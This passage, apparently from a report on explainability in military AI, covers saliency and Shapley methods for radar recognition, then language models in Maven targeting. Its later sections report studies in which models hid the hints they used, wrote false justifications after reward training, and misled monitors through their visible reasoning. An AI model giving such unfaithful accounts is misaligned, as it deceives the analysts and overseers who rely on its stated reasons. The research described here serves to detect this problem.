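These figures show that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Shaya's next experiment comes closer to showing that. A network trained on two simple scenes was 96.8% accurate in those scenes and 22.8% accurate in three new, more cluttered ones. When Shaya gave the network only the vehicles, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been lowering its accuracy. Another network, first trained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the 99.1% score on whole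 MSTAR images but reached 79.2% with the vehicle removed. It relied more on the background, which its accuracy on whole images did not reveal.

Shaya wants developers to report accuracy on the background alone and on the vehicle alone beside every main accuracy figure. This takes two extra training runs and no explanation method. However, as with metamorphic testing, someone first has to suspect that the model is relying on the background.

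### Heatmaps

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. For an image, the result is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the parts that contributed most.

The simplest heatmaps use derivatives, as training does, but take them with respect to pixels instead of parameters. A gradient heatmap shows ∂S/∂x_i, the rate at which the tank score S changes as pixel x_i gets slightly brighter. If the derivative is 12 for a pixel on the sand and 3 for one on the turret, the score is four times as sensitive to the sand pixel.

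Sensitivity can be misleading, however. If the turret has already pushed the score as high as it will go, making a turret pixel a little brighter changes nothing, and the map leaves the turret dark. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank image b, fading in the real image x, and adding up the gradients along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

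Grad-CAM, another common method, uses the larger patterns that a network detects in its late layers and produces a blurred patch of colour instead of a map of individual pixels.

Heatmaps can help designers find faults in radar recognition networks. Shaya describes a 2018 study in which Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM to produce heatmaps for a network that was 97.6% accurate on the MSTAR dataset. For six of the ten vehicle types, the maps indicated that the network relied on clutter, the radar term for echoes from the surroundings. A designer who saw those maps could paste the vehicles onto other backgrounds and retrain the network.

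A heatmap shows which part of an image a network uses, but not what the network does with it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates this with a photograph of a Siberian husky, for which the heatmap of evidence for "husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Similarly, the maps for "tank" and "lorry" might both outline the vehicle, and an operator who saw only the map for "tank" would be reassured without good reason. Designers can easily guard against this by also checking the map for the second most likely label.

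Some of a network's errors do not come from any particular part of the image. In another experiment, Shaya trained a network on 30 vehicle types seen from both a shallow and a steep angle, and on ten types seen only from the shallow angle. When tested on steep-angle images of those ten types, the network recognised 9.0% of them and assigned 89.5% to one of the other 30 types. Shaya suspects that the network had learned to associate the steep angle with those 30 types. A heatmap of such a mistake might well highlight the vehicle, as a designer would hope, because the angle changes how the whole vehicle looks.

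### Testing the heatmaps

If a heatmap describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) checked this with a test that became a standard reference. They replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

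Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients, hardly changed, even though the network had lost everything it had learned. With integrated gradients, the numbers changed but the outline of a bird in the picture remained visible, so a person could easily have missed the difference. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and guided backpropagation still produced plausible maps.

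"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no trained model. An edge detector will outline a tank neatly regardless of what the classifier computes. Engineers looking for the sand fault in such a map would see outlines from the photograph but learn nothing about the model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the test depends on the task. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A method that fails on one task may therefore work on another. Passing also shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

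Deletion tests are more demanding. The tester removes a few per cent of the image at a time, starting with the parts that the heatmap ranks highest, and records how fast the model's confidence falls. A small area under the curve means that the highlighted parts mattered to the model. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a large area is better.

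Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran both tests on seven heatmap methods, using a classifier of breast scans. The task is civilian, but like radar recognition it involves images that people find hard to read. When they removed patches from the model's computation altogether, deleting them in random order gave an area of 0.512. The two best methods both scored 0.336, and the others fell in between. Those two, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, were much better than chance at identifying what the model used.

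When Poolpol and colleagues painted the patches black instead, random deletion and Grad-CAM scored nearly the same, at 0.355 and 0.347. One method did slightly worse than random. The scores were probably this close because a scan with black squares looks unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence drops sharply no matter where the squares are. The order of the two best methods also depended on the kind of masking and on whether the test covered the whole image or just the highest-ranked 30%. The classifier was right only 57% of the time and the test set had 116 scans, so these rankings may not hold for other models.

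In another result relevant to the husky and the flute, Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, when Poolpol and colleagues averaged each map over all the possible labels. Much of its advantage came from distinguishing the evidence for different labels, so a heatmap that looks the same for every label has probably lost most of its value.

Testers can also check the importance ranking as a whole. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) does this with a score called SaCo for a network that reads a pulse from video. To calculate the score, testers divide the pixels into equal groups by importance, mask each group in turn, and check for every pair whether masking the supposedly more important group changes the output more. The score runs from −1, when every pair is in the wrong order, to 1, when every pair is in the right order. SaCo also depends on masking, so a military tester would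 want to try several kinds of masking before trusting the result.

### Shapley values

Inputs often work together, which makes it hard to divide the credit among them. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, do this by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when each input arrives. For input i among a set N of n inputs, the value is

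φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their real values. The others take a baseline value, such as an average.

Suppose that a classifier scores vehicles from 0 to 100 as possible missile launchers, using heat, shape and location. It gives a relief lorry 90. With invented figures, the engineers run it on all eight combinations:

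| Inputs with their real values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Heat | 20 |
| Shape | 30 |
| Location | 40 |
| Heat and shape | 50 |
| Heat and location | 60 |
| Shape and location | 60 |
| All three | 90 |

Location adds 30 points when it comes first, 40 after heat, 30 after shape, and 40 when it comes last. There are six possible orders. Location comes first in two of them and last in two, and it follows only heat in one and only shape in another. Its Shapley value is therefore

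φ_location = (2 × 30 + 40 + 30 + 2 × 40) / 6 = 35

The same calculation gives 25 for shape and 20 for heat. The three values add up to 80, the difference between the real score of 90 and the baseline score of 10. An engineer who sees that location contributed most might discover that the lorry had parked near a known launch site.

The scores depend on the baseline. The calculation above replaced the lorry's location with an ordinary stretch of road. If the engineers had used the launch site instead, the real location would have added nothing, so location would have scored 0 and heat and shape 25 each, even with the same model and the same lorry. Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure the lorry against different baselines, and an operator who sees only the numbers cannot tell which baseline the engineers used.

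A radar image of 128 by 128 pixels has 2^16,384 combinations of pixels, too many for this calculation. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) therefore divided each MSTAR image into three regions (the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter), which reduced the number of combinations to eight. They used random noise as the baseline because a radar shadow is dark, and a baseline of zero would have made it look as if the shadow were already missing.

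In eight networks, background clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit. The network with the largest clutter share was also the most accurate on the test images, at 98.2%. These shares measure how much networks that see the whole image rely on the background, which Shaya's figure of 73.3% does not. In one network, the vehicle made a negative contribution for some vehicle types, so replacing it with noise would have raised the score for the right answer.

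*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) uses these shares to test a training method that teaches networks to ignore changes in the background. In six networks, the method reduced clutter's share from between 24% and 44% to below 9%.

Such shares are a rough guide, not a fixed property of a network. Li and colleagues found clutter shares of 36% for a small network called A-ConvNet and 34% for a much larger one called MVGGNet. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) reports 28% and 56% for the same two networks, using different scenes and dividing the image into two regions. A designer can use Shapley values to check whether a network relies on the background and whether a change has helped. But designers should be wary of any rule that sets a maximum share without specifying the regions, the baseline and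 the test images.

### Counterfactuals

Sometimes it is more useful to know what would have changed the output. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input x that would have done so:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where f(x) is the model's label, x′ is the altered input and d measures the size of the change.

Suppose the system applies the label "missile launcher" at a score of 55 or more. The table shows that moving the lorry to an ordinary road would lower its score from 90 to 50 and remove the label, while changing only its heat or only its shape would lower the score to 60 and leave the label in place. The operator could then read that the system would not have flagged the lorry on an ordinary road. Anyone can verify this counterfactual by running the model on the altered input, so it is easier to check than a heatmap.

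It is also much narrower. At a threshold of 65, changing any one of the three inputs would remove the label, but the operator might see only the change the program found first. Someone also has to define "smallest" by deciding how many degrees of heat count as much as a kilometre of distance. Rudin points out that this weighting may differ from case to case. Her example is a loan applicant who learns that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan, although another change might have been easier for that person.

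Rudin also points out that people often know things that the model does not use. In targeting, an analyst may have a message from an aid agency about a convoy on that road, and the counterfactual does not show how much this should lower the score.

With images, the smallest change that alters the model's output is often useless as an explanation, because in a brittle model it may be too faint for a person to see. The designer learns that the model is fragile, but not which parts of a tank it recognises. To get an intelligible explanation, engineers have to restrict the search to meaningful changes, such as removing the gun barrel or replacing the sand with grass.

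### Agents trained by reward

A system such as Centaur, the air combat software, makes a long series of decisions, choosing each one for its expected effect on later rewards. An explanation of what mattered in a single image would therefore leave out most of the reason for a decision. The designers wrote the reward, so they at least know what the system was trained to maximize.

The reward is usually a sum of parts. Kar, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI*, trained a simulated jet to reach and hit a target while dealing with an enemy aircraft. It earned 200 points for hitting the target and 100 for hitting the enemy, and lost 1,000 if the mission failed, with smaller rewards for such things as getting closer. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) gives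 the general form, in which the reward for taking action a in situation s is

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

with one term for each objective c. Developers can train the agent to predict the future total of each term separately. The agent then picks the action with the highest sum, and the separate predictions explain the choice. Suppose that a jet turns left when it could have fired:

| Expected future reward | Turn left | Shoot |
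|---|---|---|
| Hitting the target | 60 | 80 |
| Survival | −10 | −45 |
| Ammunition | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 49 | 32 |

The agent predicted that shooting would score 20 points more for hitting the target, but that turning would score 35 more for survival and 2 more for ammunition. Survival was therefore the main reason the jet turned. If the agent does choose by adding up these predictions, this explanation accurately describes that last step. It does not show why the agent predicted so much danger from shooting, and that prediction may rest on a misleading cue.

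Reward decomposition has been close to military use for some time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an application to close air combat. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for combat beyond visual range, lets developers inspect separate reward terms, such as those for missile launches, evasion and survival. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines reward decomposition with heatmaps and flight paths, so that each covers some of what the others leave out.

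The rewards an agent receives can differ from the rewards it expects, though. Kar and colleagues compared the average reward for the jet's chosen actions with the reward that other actions would have brought. When the jet fired, firing brought a higher reward than the alternatives. This shows that the choice was good under the designers' scoring, but a network could make good choices for reasons that have little to do with that scoring. The jet succeeded in 825 of 1,000 test flights, and a designer would probably learn more from the 175 unsuccessful ones.

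The explanation is also limited to the objectives that someone wrote down. If the reward has no term for civilian aircraft, the table will never show that the agent ignored one.

A pilot or test engineer may want to understand the agent's general behaviour instead of a single turn. Nobody can watch thousands of simulated flights, so a program can select the key decisions. One way is to score each situation by how much the choice of action matters, where Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects:

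I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

In level flight far from any enemy, the agent's predicted scores for its best and worst actions might differ by 2 points. With a missile approaching, they might differ by 500, and the program would include that moment in a short set of clips. Engineers can use these to see how the agent behaves in critical moments and where it seems reckless. But the program relies on the agent's own predictions to select the clips. If the agent wrongly predicts that flying close to an airliner will do no harm, the difference will be small and the program will leave that moment out. Engineers should therefore add clips of failures and of situations they themselves consider dangerous.

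### Features and circuits inside a network

All these methods relate inputs or rewards to outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what happens in between. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something recognisable, and circuits, which are groups of features that together produce a behaviour.

Single neurons are poor candidates for features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The most popular remedy since about 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rewrite the main network's activity x, a list of n numbers, as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

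x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j

Here d_j is a pattern and z_j is its strength, which is zero for nearly all patterns at any moment. If one pattern appeared whenever an image contained sand, engineers could label it "sand", switch it off and see whether the tank score fell. A drop would be better evidence that the model relies on sand than a heatmap would be, because the engineers would have changed the computation itself.

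By 2025 researchers had extended this to circuit tracing, which draws a graph of how features in a language model influence one another and the output. People then have to work out what each feature in the graph means. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) calls this step labour-intensive and uses another language model to do it. This saves time but makes the explanation depend on a second opaque model.

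It is hard to know whether the features that sparse autoencoders find are really there. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, all four reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. They mainly found the most frequent features. This would be a serious gap for a weapon, because a protective emblem on an ambulance probably appears much less often in the training data than sand does.

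Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose important parts they had fixed at random values or kept close to random. On an automatic measure of how easily the features could be described, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. When the researchers used features to edit specific facts, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. A sensible label and a successful edit are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has discovered how the model works. Adebayo and colleagues drew the same lesson from heatmaps eight years earlier, also through a comparison with something random.

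In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it, and say this gap may widen as models grow. They list problems such as features that never activate, duplicate features and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. They also warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. The recent work they cover is mostly about transformers, the type of network behind language models, and they leave open whether the methods transfer to other designs.

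A designer can currently use a model's internal features to form suspicions about what it computes, and can test them by switching features off. These methods cannot yet show that a model contains no dangerous shortcut, because the dictionary of features may have missed it.

### Models simple enough to read

To avoid these difficulties, Rudin proposes using models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, it would be the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are.

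An explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still be unfaithful, because it may use different inputs to reach them. For example, a classifier might identify launchers by their heat and shape. A rule that every vehicle near the launch site is a launcher could produce the same labels in a district where the hot, launcher-shaped vehicles were also the only ones near the site.

Sources disagree on whether readable models are less accurate. Mohan's *Managing Expectations* (2022), a brief on military uses of explainable AI, states that more explainable systems perform worse because they process information more simply. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off holds in general, and criticises a well-known chart of it from the Pentagon's explainable AI programme, which was not based on data. Her best-known counterexample compares two ways of predicting whether someone will be arrested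 again. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use, draws on more than 130 factors. A machine-learned list of three rules, using age, sex and previous offences, was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. However, COMPAS is not a learned model, so the comparison shows little about neural networks.

Recent tests on tables of data, where each column has a meaning, mostly support her. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares a model that shows how much weight it gave each past example with an opaque model of similar design. Their average accuracies across 55 datasets were within 0.12 percentage points of each other, and the interpretable model was about half a point less accurate than the strongest opaque version. The interpretable model shows which past examples counted, but not why a neural network rated them as similar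 to the new case.

How much performance developers lose by using a readable model depends on which one they choose. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, a simple weighted sum of the inputs scored 0.782, against 0.815 for the best opaque model. On another, it scored 0.358 against 0.974, while a decision tree reached 0.932. XNNTab, a readable neural network, was never more than 0.064 behind the best opaque model. Its readable features come from a sparse autoencoder, though, so someone should check that their labels are accurate.

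Readable models can have other drawbacks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen kinds on 216 datasets and found that models designed to be as short as possible took significantly longer to train. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons and finds a small loss of accuracy in pharmaceutical tasks but no direct trade-off in public policy questions.

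Among military systems, this evidence applies best to those that score people or vehicles from records, as Lavender does. A force buying an opaque system of this kind could reasonably ask the supplier how well one with readable rules performs on the same data. Rudin proposes requiring this comparison. An analyst who can read the rules can also notice when one is absurd or ignores something the analyst knows.

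It is harder to build a readable model for raw sensor data, because a single radar pixel means nothing by itself and a short list of rules about pixels would be inaccurate and unreadable. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can still make a network readable in some ways without losing accuracy.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, attempted this for radar. Radar engineers know how simple shapes such as cylinders, edges and corners reflect radio waves. Wang and colleagues made a network express its internal features as a combination of components built from such reflections, usually six, and then weigh the components to reach a decision:

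Σ_i r_i λ_i = prediction

where r_i is a component and λ_i is its weight. On MSTAR the method was 99.96% accurate with its largest training set, so readability cost practically nothing there. On radar images of six kinds of aircraft it reached 90.7%, and on six kinds of ship 85.1%.

The average for ships does not show that the method recognised none of the 165 general cargo ships in the test and only 31% of the fishing vessels. Readable weights did not prevent these failures, although they might help an engineer find the cause. The components also have limits. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026) points out that methods of this kind often miss parts of an aircraft that reflect weakly, so the readable description can leave out a wing or tail.

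A near-perfect score on MSTAR also does not answer the question Shaya raised. An engineer could see from the weights that a strong reflection from a corner counted heavily towards "tank", but would still have to blank out the vehicle to learn whether the corner was part of the tank or the ground beside it.

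## Whether a language model's stated reasons can be relied on

Engineers have to run a separate program to get a heatmap or a Shapley value. A language model learns from large amounts of text and replies in text, so an analyst can ask it for the reasons for an answer and read them seconds later. But the model produces those reasons in the same way as any other text, and they may not describe how it reached its answer.

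### Language models in the Maven system

The Maven Smart System is the American armed forces' main AI software for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the system combines drone video, satellite images and other data on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets, which people are supposed to check, and a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike them. Language models answer analysts' questions, work on documents that users upload, and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Palantir, the main contractor, supplies these tools, and Anthropic's model Claude powered them at least until the spring of 2026.

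Officials have confirmed only part of what the press has reported about the 2026 operations against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that advanced AI tools sift data in seconds and that humans will always decide what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that other senior officials named Maven and said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (Cumhuriyet, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official said in June that American forces had used Grok, xAI's language model, in the strikes on Iran.

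The evidence that the US military used Claude in the Iran war comes from the press. Angelo (2026), in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that it did. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises two more reports. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Guardian added that the system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Both reports describe the whole system, and Claude's share of the work is not public. The Soufan Center (2026) thinks it likely that Central Command used Claude within Maven, but infers this from earlier deployments. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months,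 and which language model Maven uses now is unconfirmed.

An analyst needs to know which component did what before asking for an explanation. Suppose Maven's recommendation algorithm ranks one aircraft first after comparing distance, fuel and time to strike. When the analyst asks the language model why, the model can report the real comparison only if it has access to the algorithm's figures. Without them, it can still write a sensible paragraph about the aircraft's advantages, and the analyst might not notice that the paragraph is a guess about how another program reached its result.

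### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one and adds it. No step looks up how the model arrived at its earlier words. Training favours explanations like those a knowledgeable person would write, so they are convincing even when they are wrong about the model.

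If the answer comes first, the written reasons cannot have contributed to it. Many recent models therefore write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. For a question q, written reasoning r and answer a, the probability of the whole output is

P(r, a | q) = P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

When a model writes its reasoning r before its answer a, the reasoning can affect the answer because it is part of the input when the model produces a. But if P(a | q, r), the probability of the answer given the question q and the reasoning, stays about the same whatever r contains, the model would have given that answer anyway.

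Researchers can test whether a model depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes experiments in which researchers shortened, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that models could still reach the right answer after such changes. The written steps were evidently unnecessary in those cases.

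Even when a language model's answer depends on its stated reasoning, the answer also depends directly on the question, so something in the question can change the answer without appearing in the reasons.

### Planting a hint

In the standard test of whether a model's stated reasons can be relied on, researchers ask it a question, record the answer, then ask again with a hint added. If the answer changes to the one the hint suggested, they check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint.

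In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions about whether a warehouse holds rockets or ordinary goods. The testers then add a note saying that the brigade commander thinks it holds rockets, and 40 answers change from "goods" to "rockets". If the model's reasoning mentions the note in 10 of those 40 cases and discusses only fences and lorries in the other 30, the mention rate is 25%. A few answers might have changed anyway, because models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the testers should also repeat the questions without the note.

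The Brazilian article *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) reports on a study of this kind that Anthropic published in April 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint. Both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the second experiment shows that training can reward an answer without making the stated reasons for it true.

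Later studies found that the rate depends heavily on the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles, and its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. Leaving out a correct hint can still mislead an analyst. Suppose an informant reports that the warehouse holds rockets, and the model is given the report. If the model's stated reasons mention only the drone video, the analyst may count the informant and the model as two independent sources, even though the model's answer was partly based on the informant's report.

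In the same paper, three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison used only one type of hint. The problem also arises when researchers plant no hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as different arguments for the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether depot A is larger than depot B and when asked whether B is larger than A, with a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models did better on the whole, but were still not entirely faithful.

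Mention rates may also exaggerate the problem. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that had failed the mention test. This is somewhat reassuring for an engineer who wants to know whether the written steps led to the answer. It is less useful to the analyst, who needs to know that the answer relies on a commander's opinion and would not learn this from an explanation that omits it, even if other measures accepted that explanation.

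### Using visible reasoning as evidence

An incomplete account can still contain useful information. If the reasoning text cites a two-year-old lease, the analyst can check whether the lease has expired. But the analyst cannot conclude that the lease had no effect just because the text does not mention it.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates two things a reader may want to learn from the text: influence (why the model gave an answer) and process (what steps it took and what topics it considered). The hint experiments are about influence, so a low mention rate for hints does not show how reliable the text is for an analyst who wants to know about process, such as whether the model compared the dates of two images.

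OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. But the reasoning can also mislead the reader. Exame describes a simulation in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used one OpenAI model to check another's actions for violations. The checking model missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the number of records. It has not published the cause either, but the reasoning may have made the violations look justified, and it could mislead a human reader in the same way.

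Visible reasoning will probably become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and others, measured how well models can solve problems without writing out any reasoning, an ability that gives them less need to put the important steps in the text. It also measured how well models can control what their written reasoning contains, which makes it easier for them to leave something out.

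The study found that the first ability improves as a model gets better at predicting text, before any later training. Researchers measure this skill by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ_i ln p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N tokens in a real text. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens every time. Lower perplexity is better, and developers work hard to reduce it. Some changes to a network's architecture also improved reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the text. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, has since collected further evidence on perplexity that points the same way.

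Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies, since neither directly measures how often a reader would catch a problem. They still conclude that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. An armed force that replaces its language model with a more capable one should therefore repeat its tests of stated reasons on the new model.

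Analysts may not see a model's reasoning at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic could provide the text or a model-written summary, but for some of its models it omitted both by default. Military contracts may differ from these commercial terms. If they do not, an analyst could be reading a model's summary of an account that was already incomplete.

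### Sources an analyst can open

A different approach is to stop relying on the model's account and ask for evidence that people can check themselves. Suppose that the model concludes that the warehouse holds rockets and gives a source for each claim. With invented details, an analyst who opens the sources might find this:

| Claim | Source cited | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|---|
| A militia rents the warehouse | Intercepted message, two years old | The message confirms a lease, but only for one year |
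| Lorries arrive there at night | Drone video from last week | Four lorries on two nights |
| The lorries carry rockets | The same drone video | Covers hide the loads |

All the sources are real and two of the claims have some support, but the most important claim has none. A fluent paragraph with three citations at the end could easily have hidden this. Checking each claim separately shows which part of a conclusion is weak and helps readers avoid overestimating the strength of a long argument. If a conclusion needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77% (0.95^5).

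A citation that passes this check shows that the document exists and supports the claim. The document may still be wrong or out of date, although an analyst who opens it can at least see the date. The citation also does not show why the model made the claim. If the analyst typed "Confirm that this warehouse holds rockets", that wording may have determined the answer before the model selected anything to cite.

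Engineers can test whether a source mattered by removing it and asking the question again, as with the counterfactuals for the relief lorry. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that source. The source may still have influenced the original answer, because another document may contain the same information. Engineers can also test the effect of the leading question by replacing it with a neutral one.

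An analyst verifying a target can often do without the model's real reasons. A recent video of rockets being unloaded at a site would be good evidence that they are there, however the model found it. Citations are a reasonable substitute for an explanation when the evidence they point to is sufficient by itself. But if the model leaves out invoices from a grocery wholesaler that are also in the files, every citation could be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. Someone has to search for evidence that the site is not a valid target without relying on the model's selection.

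Showing a model's confidence helps analysts decide where to look. But when a model writes "90% certain", it produces that figure as text, and the figure means little until testers have compared such figures with results. If only 120 of 200 past answers marked "90%" were right, analysts should read the figure as 60%. That average may no longer hold if the enemy changes its methods. Testers may also struggle to collect results, since a strike on a warehouse can destroy the evidence of what it contained.

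If six of ten runs answer "rockets" and four answer "groceries", the disagreement gives the analyst good reason to doubt the first answer. Agreement is less informative, because errors can share a cause. Three models that are each wrong 10% of the time would all be wrong together in only one case in a thousand if their errors were independent, but in one case in ten if their errors all came from the same outdated file. The UK AI Security Institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, which also limits the value of using one model to check another's claims.

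Checking these claims takes time. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help. If each target rested on five claims and each claim took three minutes to check, the work would take 250 hours. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Each member of a 20-person team would need 12.5 hours to check the claims, not counting any search for what the model had missed. Analysts can check fixed sites weeks before a campaign, which would leave less to check on the day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, who describes the time available to review targets that appear during the fighting as "exceedingly small".

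## Whether an explanation still holds after the system has learned

A heatmap or a Shapley value describes, at best, the version of the model that engineers used to produce it. After further training changes the parameters, the model may give the same answer for a different reason. When people retrain a system between missions, each release can make the old explanations wrong. If the system learns in the field, an explanation could go out of date during a single flight.

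### What changes when a model updates

Drift is a common reason for updating a model. The enemy's tyres changed what tanks look like, but drift does not always show in the pictures. If the enemy starts moving rockets in ordinary lorries, the lorries look the same as before, but the label "civilian" is now sometimes wrong.

Catastrophic forgetting happens because training on new cases moves parameters on which a model's old skills also depend. *Tree of Concepts* (2026), which deals with changing clinical data, measures both plasticity, which is how well the updated model does on the newest batch of data, and stability, which is how well it does on average on earlier batches:

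plasticity = M(h_t, D_t)

stability = (1 / (t − 1)) · Σ_{j<t} M(h_t, D_j)

Here h_t is the model after update t, D_j is batch j, and M is a measure such as accuracy. Stability is an average, so for version 8 of the vehicle recogniser it would have fallen only from 99.45% to 99.1%, even though that version mistook eight times as many ordinary lorries for tanks.

An enemy can also try to choose what the model learns. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in its 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy* that an adversary might "mis-train" a learning system by presenting it with misleading circumstances, though it gave no example of this happening. For example, an enemy could hide the shape of its tanks but leave their engines running until the recogniser depended on heat, and then insulate the engines.

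As a system learns, test results and operators' expectations go out of date along with explanations. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) predicts that operators will find it harder to keep an accurate picture of how a system works as it learns, and adds that even conventional software can be updated remotely with little notice to its operator. An operator who has learned to trust the recogniser in snow may keep trusting it after an update that made it worse in those conditions.

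### A running score for each feature

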